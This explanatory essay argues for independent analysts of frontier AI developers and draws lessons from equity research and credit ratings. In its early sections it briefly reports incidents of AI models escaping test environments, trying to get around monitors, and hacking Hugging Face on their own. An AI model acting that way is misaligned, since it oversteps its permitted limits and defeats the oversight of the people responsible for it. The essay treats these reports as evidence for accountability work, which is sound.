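# Building independent analysis of frontier AI developers

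## What an independent analyst of AI developers would do, and for whom

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An independent analyst would follow these companies from outside and publish judgments about what they can build, what resources they have and how they handle risk. Investors have long had similar analysis of ordinary companies from brokerage analysts, credit rating agencies and short sellers who profit by exposing bad accounts. So far, a less organized mix of testers, academics, reporters and newsletter writers has covered AI developers.

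Here, an *analyst* is any outsider who continuously follows a company and publishes judgments about it, with or without access to private information. In finance, *coverage* is an analyst's standing commitment to follow a named company and report on it at regular intervals and after major events.

### What developers know and outsiders do not

A developer knows how capable its unreleased models are, how much computing power went into them and how often they misbehaved in testing. Outsiders know only what the developer publishes and what leaks.

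*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and that these models are hard to contain or control in internal tests. Readers cannot learn from these anonymous sources how much more powerful the models are. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which offers some public corroboration, but a proof is weak evidence of how the same model behaves when nobody is checking its work.

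Safety failures are even harder to see. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps such as escaping a test environment or trying to get around a monitor. Some came from tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and investigators knew of no real-world harm from most of the incidents. But many were not public, so outsiders could not tell which were serious. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, disclosed a security breach. OpenAI did not say until days later that its own models were responsible (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*).

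The third gap is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored thirteen companies out of 100 for openness, found that training compute and training data are among the things companies disclose least. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the team rewrote its indicators and added companies. But some of the drop reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute as 6.00 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

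When Anthropic listed on the stock market, the gap mattered to a decision that many people had to make. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026. On 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Most people who bought or sold in the eleven days between had to decide on a price without knowing when the company's next major model would start training. A careful reader might have caught a hint on 24 November, when a spokesperson mentioned pretraining delays to Mills.

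The best available outside analysis had suggested the opposite. In October Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter, went through the registration document that Anthropic filed before selling shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay is a modest exception to that conclusion. Other news may also have moved the price that morning, and Anthropic may not have decided on the delay until after it listed. Still, everyone who knew whether the November start was in doubt worked at the company, and outsiders could not have found out by reading more closely.

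### Five roles, four questions

People who write about AI oversight often use "analyst", "evaluator" and "auditor" interchangeably. To tell the three roles apart, it helps to ask what evidence each sees, how often each reports, who pays for each and what power each has.

An *evaluator* is an organisation that tests AI models or assesses the risks a developer's work poses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Their reports each covered a system at one point in time, and companies frequently updated their systems without letting evaluators examine them again. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, are a recent exception.

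An *auditor* checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public evidence. The standard matters as much as the access, because it lets an auditor go beyond an evaluator's finding that a model is good at hacking and report that the developer lacks a safeguard it promised. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist for frontier AI. They propose four levels of assurance and place only a handful of early exercises at the lowest, including the evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

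*Rating agencies* summarize their judgment in a short grade. In debt markets, the company being graded usually pays for the grade, an arrangement called *issuer-pays*. A *regulator*, unlike the others on the list, can compel companies to cooperate. One US proposal would create a regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and a federal agency supervises. Developers would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

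| Role | Evidence it sees | How often it reports | Who usually pays | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Public material, interviews, own estimates; sometimes private information | Continuously, and after major events | Subscribers, brokerages or donors | Persuasion |
| Evaluator | The model, mostly through ordinary access | Typically once per model | Donors, governments or the developer | Publication, within the limits of any contract |
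| Auditor | Internal records, systems and staff | Periodically | The company under audit | Can refuse to confirm a claim |
| Rating agency | Public accounts plus information from the company | A standing grade, with revisions | The company under rating | The grade affects what lenders charge |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | As the law requires | Taxpayers or an industry levy | Fines, conditions, bans |

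One organisation can hold more than one of these roles, as METR does. The analyst has the least power of the five and often the least evidence, but adds continuity by following a developer over time. An evaluator's report covers one question about one model in one month, and somebody then has to notice when the developer changes the model, the policy, or the person in charge of the policy.

### Who would use the analysis

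Investors are the obvious users, and the market already provides some analysis for them. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that the investment bank Needham began coverage of Anthropic around the first day of trading, with a "buy" recommendation and a target price of $150. Better analysis of training schedules and safety problems would change what investors are willing to pay for a share, since either can delay a product.

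Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers now exclude harm from AI altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and badly described. An insurer that could compare developers' records might cover this harm and set premiums according to whose model the client uses.

Business customers face a narrower decision about which jobs to let a model do without a person approving each step. Developers publish some relevant figures. Anthropic disclosed, as Mills reported, that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs in adversarial tests where the task could not be solved any other way. A bank's technology department can do little with that number unless it also has rival models' results on the same test and some warning when an update changes any model's results. At present, each customer has to work this out for itself or rely on the developer's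 claims.

Legislators must decide what should trigger a review. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several bills under consideration, including the federal FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers retain licensed auditors who report to federal overseers. The plan for testing before release would instead tie the review to a model's release, which may be the wrong trigger. Mills found people at Anthropic and OpenAI debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and a review tied to release would never cover those models. If legislators had regular outside reports on how developers use their unreleased models, they could judge whether to tie the review to internal use instead.

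Engineers and researchers choose where to work, and developers compete hard for them. *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* proposes giving job applicants scorecards that rate companies on safety, because people have some sense of the top three companies and much less of the newer ones. An applicant with two offers knows less than a large donor quoted in the paper, who had talked to the founder of one new company several times and still had "no idea what they think about AI safety".

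Members of the public have the broadest interest but are in the weakest position. Nolan reported that, days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei has long defended the company as focused on safety and as raising standards for other developers. A voter deciding whether to back binding limits on AI development has to weigh these two claims but has almost no way to do so.

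### Why the market supplies too little of it

Nobody seems to be selling this analysis already, despite its many potential users, because published analysis is what economists call a public good. One reader's use leaves just as much for the next, and it is hard to exclude those who did not pay. As an invented example, suppose that proper coverage of the main developers costs $3 million a year, and that 2,000 insurers, funds and corporate customers would each gain $5,000 from it. The total gain is $10 million, more than three times the cost. Yet no single user would spend $3 million to gain $5,000, and each does best by waiting for the others to pay. A paywall helps raise money, but it shuts out the voters, job applicants and legislative staff who have the least information.

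A paywall does not solve another problem, which is that the users most able to pay are investors, and they pay for analysis of what moves the share price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. This is unsurprising, since a securities filing is meant to inform buyers of securities. But brokerage research has the same readers, so it will tend to leave out the same risks. A failure that mostly hurts other people matters to shareholders only to the extent that it costs the company money.

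Wan and colleagues, who call transparency about AI companies "an essential public good", do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is poorest. Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that developers who pass rigorous audits will win business from cautious customers. They point to Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation that manufacturers pay because buyers avoid goods without its mark. This could well work for audits, but it makes the company under scrutiny the client. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI would face the same risk, because the field has only a few large potential clients.

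The standard way to fund a public good is through taxes. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have. (Clark worked at Anthropic at the time.) One reason not to rely on governments alone is that most struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to match the industry's speed, as Brundage and colleagues observe. The remaining source of funding is philanthropy, which produced the most specific proposal for an analyst of AI developers.

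### Hazell's "AI lab monitor"

In 2025 Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, published a personal list of projects that might reduce catastrophic risk from AI. One was an "AI lab monitor", an independent organisation or one sufficiently talented person who would analyse frontier developers' safety practices in meticulous detail.

The monitor would track how developers test their models and which safeguards they actually use. It would check whether they keep to their responsible scaling policies, which are published commitments to add protections as models reach stated levels of capability, and suggest where those policies could be stronger. It would also examine each company's corporate governance and its plans for a period of very rapid AI progress. Hazell wanted a constant stream of short analyses on particular topics and, perhaps every quarter, a scorecard rating the developers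 on the main dimensions. The argument for a dedicated monitor was that a developer can make a very important change to a security requirement or test procedure in a few lines of a long technical report, so somebody should have the job of noticing.

The first few months would be cheap. Hazell suggested setting up automatic feeds of the developers' blog posts, papers and job advertisements, then writing a few short pieces to learn what readers find useful. Meanwhile the monitor would get to know current and former employees and build an audience through a newsletter, a website and journalists who cover AI.

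Hazell offered all this as intuition and did not estimate how much risk it would remove. There is some evidence about the scorecards' effect. When Wan and colleagues asked companies for reports for their 2024 index, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The decline a year later suggests that such pressure fades. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle of the 2025 table, and the index team guesses that big companies want to avoid a bad rank but have little reason to seek a top one. A quarterly scorecard might therefore do more to improve the worst performers than the best.

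The larger limitation is that all the evidence in the starting plan is public, apart from conversations with employees. A monitor that followed this plan would probably notice if a developer weakened a policy, but miss an incident the developer kept secret. It would also leave out most of a developer's finances and computing, which an investor or an insurer would want alongside the safety record.

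### Why demand rose in 2026

Since Hazell wrote, developers have begun to promise outside scrutiny. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord, and Amodei has asked lawmakers to require independent testing, audits and embedded evaluators, as Nolan reported. Each promise gives outsiders something specific to check, starting with whether the company kept it and how much the auditor was allowed to see.

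Ordinary savers can also now own these companies directly. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of its offering for retail investors. The listing raised $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The securities filings that come with a listing make new facts public, but somebody has to read them, and few of these retail investors could commission their own research.

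## Equity research: what continuous coverage of companies achieves

Few small shareholders commission research, but many can read the research that banks and brokerages produce to attract business. The analysts at these firms are the *sell side*. The *buy side* consists of pension funds, mutual funds and hedge funds, whose analysts advise the funds' own managers and publish almost nothing. Independent research firms earn most of their income from subscriptions, and neither trade for clients nor run funds. Nearly all the evidence on whether coverage matters is about sell-side analysts, because commercial databases record their forecasts.

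### From the first report to the daily note

A sell-side analyst usually specialises in one industry. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) reports an average of about nine companies per analyst between 1983 and 2000.

Coverage starts with a long report on how the company makes money and what could go wrong. The report is based on a financial model, a spreadsheet that turns assumptions about customers, prices and costs into a forecast of profit. For an invented software company with 100 million shares, the analyst might expect 10 million subscribers to pay $240 a year each, for revenue of $2.4 billion. After costs of $2 billion, the profit is $400 million, or $4 a share. If similar companies sell for 20 times their yearly profit, the analyst sets a target price of $80 and rates the shares a "buy" if they trade well below that.

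Suppose the company then announces that it has only 9 million subscribers. With the same costs, the forecast profit falls to $160 million and the target to $32. A 10% shortfall in subscribers has cut the estimated value by 60%, which few readers would guess from the announcement. The model also records what the analyst expected, so the analyst cannot later claim to have seen the shortfall coming.

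*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) describes how analysts' research reached clients in the 1990s. Analysts gave urgent news straight to their bank's salespeople, who called the clients most likely to trade on it. They shared less urgent opinions on a conference call about two hours before the market opened. Longer reports took weeks or months to write and seldom moved prices. A new "buy" recommendation could take days or weeks to plan, and a committee or the legal department usually checked it. On the day it came out, the share price typically rose 3% and trading volume doubled.

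Much of an analyst's raw material is minor facts learned by talking to a company's customers, suppliers and managers. Combining many such facts into a conclusion that none of them would support alone is called *mosaic theory*. A supplier's lengthening delivery times, a run of job advertisements for repair engineers and one customer's complaint might together suggest that a factory is in trouble, months before the accounts show it. US law forbids trading on important non-public information, but it lets analysts combine public facts with private ones that are individually unimportant. Shuli Ren, a columnist and former analyst, sees the same method in journalism (Ren, in *JPMorgan's OpenAI coverage is just the start*), and complains that research from the biggest banks has lost some of the craft.

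### What happens when an analyst disappears

Comparing companies that have many analysts with companies that have few is weak evidence of what coverage achieves. Analysts prefer to cover good companies, and they often quietly drop a company rather than tell clients to sell it. Economists have therefore looked for cases where analysts stopped covering companies for reasons unrelated to the companies themselves.

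Kelly and Ljungqvist (2009), in *Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models*, studied 43 US brokerages that closed their research departments between 2000 and early 2008, ending coverage in 4,429 instances. On the day of a closure, the affected shares fell by between 0.45% and 1.12%, depending on the benchmark, and they had not recovered a month later. At that rate, a company worth $10 billion would lose $45 million to $112 million in market value when one analyst stopped covering it.

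Kelly and Ljungqvist use a model to explain why the price fell when nothing about the company had changed. In the model, part of a share's eventual payoff is known to everyone and part is known to nobody. The analyst publishes an estimate of the unknown part, with some error. When the analyst stops covering the company, some investors pay to work out the estimate for themselves, and the rest have to infer it from the share price. But the price also moves when people sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, so a fall might not mean bad news. This added uncertainty makes the less-informed investors want fewer shares, and the price drops until better-informed investors will buy them. The trading data fit this explanation, since institutions increased their holdings of the affected shares by about 1.4% while retail investors sold. The published version of the paper, Kelly and Ljungqvist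 (2012), uses three natural experiments and reaches the same conclusion.

Hedge funds replace some of the lost information with private research. Chen, Kelly and Wu found in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* that when companies lose coverage, hedge funds research them more, trade their shares more aggressively and earn higher returns on them. This limits the damage to the accuracy of prices, but small investors never see the research.

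Analysts also seem to restrain managers. In *Do Analysts Matter for Governance?*, Chen, Harford and Lin (2014) studied companies that lost analysts because of 46 brokerage closures and mergers between 2000 and 2010. When two merging brokerages both have an analyst on the same company, one of the two usually loses the job. The paper compared each company in the year before the closure or merger with the year after. The typical company lost one analyst out of about thirteen, and investors then valued an extra dollar of its cash 33 cents less than before, a drop of about a sixth. Cash is the easiest asset for managers to waste, so the drop indicates how much more waste investors expected.

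Managers' conduct also got worse. Chief executives' pay rose relative to similar companies, the stock market reacted less favourably to their acquisitions, and managers manipulated reported earnings more. Most of these effects came from companies that had few analysts to begin with. Where about five analysts had followed a company, losing one cut the value of an extra dollar by 59 cents, or roughly a quarter. In the most heavily covered third of companies, the effect was too small to detect. The first few analysts apparently do most of the monitoring. However, the main comparison spans only two years, and other brokerages may later fill the gap.

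### Pressure to meet the forecast

*The Dark Side of Analyst Coverage* (He and Tian, 2012) used the same kind of event and found a drawback to coverage. It matched companies that lost an analyst through 59 brokerage closures and mergers with similar companies that did not. Most of the events fell around the dot-com crash, when patenting was declining generally. Patents fell by 6.6% at the companies that lost an analyst and by 19.7% at the others, a difference of about 13 percentage points.

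He and Tian argue that analyst coverage leads managers to cut long-term research to meet quarterly profit forecasts. In an earlier survey of 401 US finance chiefs, most said they would sacrifice long-term value to hit a short-term earnings target. He and Tian also found that coverage reduced patenting most at companies about to narrowly miss a forecast, where the temptation to cut research should be greatest.

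The change at companies that lost an analyst was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the result depends on the steep fall in the comparison group and on how well He and Tian matched the two groups. In a later summary, He and Tian (2013) warn against concluding that analysts harm shareholders overall, since some managers might overspend on research if nobody were watching. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Innovation*, which applied a similar design to China, found instead that companies that lost analysts innovated less. The loss of analysts who had written about innovation drove the effect. If both results are right, the topics analysts ask about may matter more than the number of analysts.

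### Why analysts lean towards "buy"

Brokerages that give readers free research recover its cost through account fees, trading commissions and investment banking, which includes *underwriting*, or selling a company's new shares to investors. According to Michaely and Womack, analysts who helped win underwriting work could receive bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who did not. They also quote an internal Morgan Stanley memo, reported in 1992, which proposed a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

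To see whether such pressures affected the advice, they examined 214 "buy" recommendations that brokers issued in the first year after listing, drawn from a sample of 391 companies that listed in 1990 and 1991. The companies' own underwriters issued 112 of these. Compared with companies of similar size, the underwriters' picks did 5.3% worse on average over the following twelve months, and the other brokers' picks did 13.1% better.

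At 12 of 14 large brokerages, "buy" recommendations did better when the company was another bank's client than when it was the brokerage's own. This suggests that bias, and not just less skill at choosing shares, explains the weaker results of underwriters' recommendations. Investors did not fully allow for the bias. Prices rose 2.7% around an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4% around another broker's. That difference may be chance, and it is far smaller than the gap that opened over the next year.

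Career incentives can bias analysts even without an underwriting deal. Hong and Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages from 1983 to 2000 and treated a move to a more prestigious brokerage as a promotion. Extremely accurate forecasters were about 52% more likely than other analysts to move up. After controlling for accuracy, analysts who often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less for analysts' careers when they covered companies that their own bank had underwritten, and it mattered less in general during the boom of the late 1990s.

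Hong and Kubik had no data on pay, so they used job moves as a stand-in for rewards. Still, the pattern suggests that forecasts can become too optimistic without anyone ordering analysts to inflate them. If brokerages prefer to hire optimists, optimists will gradually fill the best jobs.

### Two attempts at repair

After the dot-com crash, US authorities accused large investment banks of publishing biased research to please banking clients. A 2003 settlement, which eventually covered twelve banks, restricted contact between analysts and bankers. The SEC, the US securities regulator, listed payments of $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in returned profits, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education.

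Requiring banks to pay for independent research was an unusual experiment in creating a market by order. *Global Billion Dollar Settlement* reports that each bank had to contract with at least three independent research firms for five years and make their reports available to its customers. An independent consultant had the final say over which research to buy, so that the bank could not choose undemanding suppliers. Banks also had to publish their own analysts' past ratings and price targets.

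Few customers seem to have read the independent reports. Critics had expected this, arguing that individual investors do better by spreading their money across the market than by picking shares, whoever recommends them. The banks' duty to buy independent research ended after five years, but the limits on contact between analysts and bankers lasted far longer. In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the remaining limits, subject to court approval (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*). Cook supported the decision in *Time to Move On*, on behalf of the brokerage industry's self-regulator, because the general rules on equity research had changed in the meantime.

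From January 2018, European Union rules required fund managers to pay for research separately from trading, so that they would buy only the research they valued. A 2021 study by Guo and Mota found that the number of analysts per company then fell, mainly at large companies, which had plenty. Less accurate analysts tended to leave, and those who stayed made better forecasts.

That evidence suggests the rule did much of what it was meant to do. It probably did little harm at the most heavily covered companies, where Chen, Harford and Lin could detect no effect from losing an analyst. Policymakers worried more about smaller companies, which have few analysts, and the EU relaxed the rule for them in 2021. Britain let fund managers combine the payments again in 2024, and the EU adopted a similar change the same year.

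### What banks publish about OpenAI and Anthropic

JPMorgan published a report on OpenAI in 2025, while the company was still private. Ren treats it as the start of a trend, since Citigroup followed a week later with a list of about 100 private companies it would focus on. OpenAI had reportedly told investors that its revenue could grow from about $13 billion in 2025 to $174 billion in 2030. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their sales on average, so the projection implied a value of about $1.7 trillion, compared with the $500 billion then under discussion. JPMorgan's analysts gave no target price and called the projection "ambitious" because OpenAI would need about a quarter of the market to reach it.

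Ren explains that banks have a commercial motive for this work, because they want to arrange sales of private shares and then manage the money of employees who cash out. This gives banks much the same reason as underwriters to cover a company favorably, although in this case the analysts were less optimistic than the company.

Anthropic's listing has brought more conventional coverage, beginning with Needham's. In the 1990s, US rules kept a company's underwriters from publishing opinions on its shares for 25 days after a listing. If Anthropic's underwriters wait as long, their first reports will appear around 14 December 2026. Michaely and Womack's results are a reason to give those reports less weight than reports from banks that did not sell the shares, though the rules on research have tightened since their study.

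Equity research reports are about what a share is worth. In Ren's account, JPMorgan's analysis concerned revenue, market share and how quickly OpenAI could grow. A safety problem affects that kind of forecast only when it changes one of the numbers, so an analyst could reasonably leave out an incident in which an AI model tried to escape a test environment and harmed nobody.

### What would carry over to safety

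Share analysts appear to reduce some harms to people outside the companies they cover. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Jing, Keasey and colleagues, 2024) studied 303 companies that lost coverage through 35 brokerage closures and mergers. Their toxic emissions rose relative to those of similar companies by about 13% of a standard deviation, a modest amount. Analysts asked fewer environmental questions on the companies' earnings calls, and the companies became less likely to tie executives' pay to environmental goals.

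*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2018) found injury rates 33.2% higher at workplaces whose owners had lost an analyst than at comparable workplaces. That is a startlingly large effect for the loss of one analyst, which is reason for some doubt. The abstract of the journal version does not give this figure. It reports that injury rates are lower where coverage is higher, and concludes that analysts have a "subtle yet important impact" on employees' welfare.

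Safety analysts could copy most of this routine even without a share price to follow. They could take responsibility for named developers, write down what they expect before a model's release, publish quickly afterwards, and put the same questions to the same executives every quarter. The emissions study gives some reason to think the questions matter. Its effects were largest where few analysts followed a company and regulators watched less closely, which resembles the position of AI developers on safety. If the same pattern holds for them, a second or third full-time safety analyst covering a developer would be worth far more than another bank analyst writing about its revenue.

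Other parts of the arrangement depend on the share price. Executives answer analysts' questions because the answers affect what investors will pay, and often what the executives themselves earn. A developer can ignore a safety analyst with little consequence unless customers, reporters or regulators read the work. Attention from those readers may be enough to make developers respond. Liang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones and linked the difference to closer attention from the media and regulators. Share analysts can also check their forecasts against earnings every quarter. Safety analysts have no equivalent measure, so it is harder to tell which of them are good and which are only confident.

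Continuous coverage could also put harmful pressure on AI developers. Bradley and colleagues discuss work by Caskey and Ozel, who found higher injury rates, heavier workloads and cuts in safety spending at companies that had only just met or beaten analysts' profit forecasts. Developers given a quarterly safety grade might similarly spend on whatever it measures and cut back on the rest.

The emissions study also relied on public data. US law requires many plants to report their toxic releases to a public inventory, so analysts could look up the figures before an earnings call. Many of the incidents that AI developers were investigating in 2026 were not public, so an analyst would first have had to learn that they had happened.

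## Credit ratings: how a short published grade works and fails

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. A share analyst may need dozens of pages to justify a target price, but a rating agency reduces its judgment to a symbol such as BBB, which people can act on without reading the borrower's accounts. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Their record is the best available guide to what would happen if somebody published short safety grades for AI developers.

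### From request to downgrade

A company that wants to sell bonds, which are tradable loans, usually asks one or more agencies for a rating. If an agency agrees, the company gives it private information, such as internal forecasts. An analyst estimates how likely the company is to miss a payment and how much lenders would then recover. A committee votes on the grade, and the agency normally publishes it before the bonds go on sale.

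S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC down to D, for default. Plus and minus signs mark smaller steps, called notches. Grades of BBB- and above are *investment grade*, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". According to Mandel's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2020), S&P's AAA is for bonds that could withstand a downturn like the Great Depression.

After the sale, an analyst keeps watching the borrower, which the agencies call surveillance. If the borrower's prospects get worse, the committee meets again and may downgrade it.

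With complicated debt, the borrower's bank and the agency may bargain over the grade. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe this bargaining over collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) before the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, so the top one can be much safer than the pool. Banks that arranged CDOs had free use of the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely grade before they asked for it. A bank that disliked an agency's answer could change the deal, argue about the assumptions, or pay a small cancellation fee and try another agency.

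### Why a few letters have such force

In 1909 John Moody published a book that gave letter grades to most listed US railroad bonds. No law or contract referred to the grades, and public information could explain most of them. Even so, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) found in *The Value of Ratings* that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return on it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to grade AI developers from public documents, since it suggests that a clear summary can change minds without secret information.

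Modern ratings also matter because rules and contracts cite them. Many pension funds and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and insurers must keep more capital against low-rated bonds, as Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US federal agencies to remove such references from their rules, but the Federal Reserve still used ratings in 2020 to decide which corporate bonds it could buy. Private contracts use them too. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) describes a clause in Anthropic's prospectus that may release the company from some restrictions on its credit line if two of the three big agencies rate it investment grade.

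A one-notch downgrade from BBB- to BB+ can therefore shut a borrower out of much of the market, even if its chance of default has barely changed. Bernstein and colleagues point out that even ratings that contained no information could move prices through these rules. A safety grade would gain similar force if insurers or government buyers wrote it into their contracts, and developers would then have much more reason to fight over it.

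### When the borrowers began to pay

For decades, investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share the manuals without paying. Charging borrowers solved this problem and let everyone see the grades for free, but the agencies now earned their income from the companies they rated.

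*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) measured how charging borrowers affected grades. It compared each bond's S&P grade with its Moody's grade, using corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its grades were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, S&P's grades rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's grades as well.

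In a summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save a borrower roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's grades rose only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. Other things may have changed at S&P in 1974, such as how much information borrowers gave it, but better information would be unlikely to raise grades for those bonds alone.

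### Choosing the kindest rater

Grades can also be too high when every rater is honest. Suppose three raters each estimate a borrower's quality with a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each rater is right on average. If the borrower sees all three estimates and publishes only the best, however, the average error of the published grade is the expected value of the largest of three draws:

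3σ / (2√π) ≈ 0.85σ

*Rating shopping* is asking several raters for an opinion and publishing only the most favourable, which makes published grades too high on average. If raters are unbiased and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average overstatement is 0.56σ with two raters, 0.85σ with three and 1.16σ with five. If σ is one notch, choosing among three raters therefore overstates the grade by most of a notch. Real raters share data and methods, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the bias. A correlation of 0.75 halves the overstatement for three raters to 0.42σ.

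An investor who knew that the borrower had asked three raters could subtract the bias, but investors seldom know this. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, as saying that there was a lot of rating shopping and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired. One defence is to use the middle of three grades, because its average error is zero. A major bond index began doing this in 2005. Anthropic's credit line requires two investment-grade ratings, which would have the same effect if all three agencies rated the company.

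The formula also shows that issuers gain more from shopping when raters disagree more. This is the main point of a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp, in which raters truthfully report what they find and some investors take the published grade at face value. Raters disagree more about assets that are hard to assess, so the issuers of those assets have more to gain from choosing among ratings. AI safety is much harder to assess than an ordinary company's ability to repay a loan, so shopping would probably be a worse problem in a market for safety grades.

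Bolton and colleagues add raters who may lie. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability *p*. The issuer pays a rater only if it wants the rating published. A rater that calls a bad investment good earns the fee, but loses future business if the investment defaults. In the two-period version, honesty is more profitable only if the future business is worth more than 1/*p* times the profit from lying now. If bad investments default one time in five, the future business must be worth more than five times that profit.

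In the model, competition between raters can also hurt investors. Suppose each honest rater is right 80% of the time. One rater will approve 20% of bad investments, but at least one of two raters will approve 36%. With shopping allowed, a single honest rater therefore serves investors better than two honest rivals, though two honest rivals are still better than one dishonest monopolist. Bolton and colleagues expect the most inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and defaults are less likely to expose the rater.

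### What went wrong before 2008

In 2007 and 2008 the agencies downgraded huge numbers of securities they had recently called safe. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) found that home loans backed 64% of the downgraded securities. By October 2008, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion, AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion on CDOs built from other asset-backed securities.

The published version of the CDO study, Griffin and Tang (2012), examined 916 of these products using data from one of the three big agencies. The agency used a model to calculate how much of each CDO deserved AAA, and its staff could then adjust the result. According to the 2009 draft, 84% of the adjustments were upward. They added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the share of a CDO that received AAA.

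The agency increased the AAA share most for the CDOs that were weakest under the model. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, that share was 42.6% of the deal, but the agency rated 69.4% AAA. In the top fifth, it made practically no adjustment. The manager's experience and extra protections such as insurance did not explain the pattern, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The agency also applied its own standard for how often AAA debt could default leniently, and more than 90% of the AAA tranches rated before April 2007 met only the AA standard.

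If the agency had followed its model and its stated standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, eight notches lower. Shopping among honest raters could hardly produce an error that large. The data don't show why staff made the adjustments, and an SEC search of more than two million emails found little beyond some embarrassing remarks, including an analyst's comment that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But the adjustments made the forecasts worse, whereas honest expert judgment should have improved them.

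### Rivals that helped and rivals that hurt

After each failure, politicians have called for more competition among agencies. Becker and Milbourn tested the idea by following Fitch's growth. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Where its share grew most, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades, and those grades were less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default. Companies with speculative grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment grades in industries where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large one.

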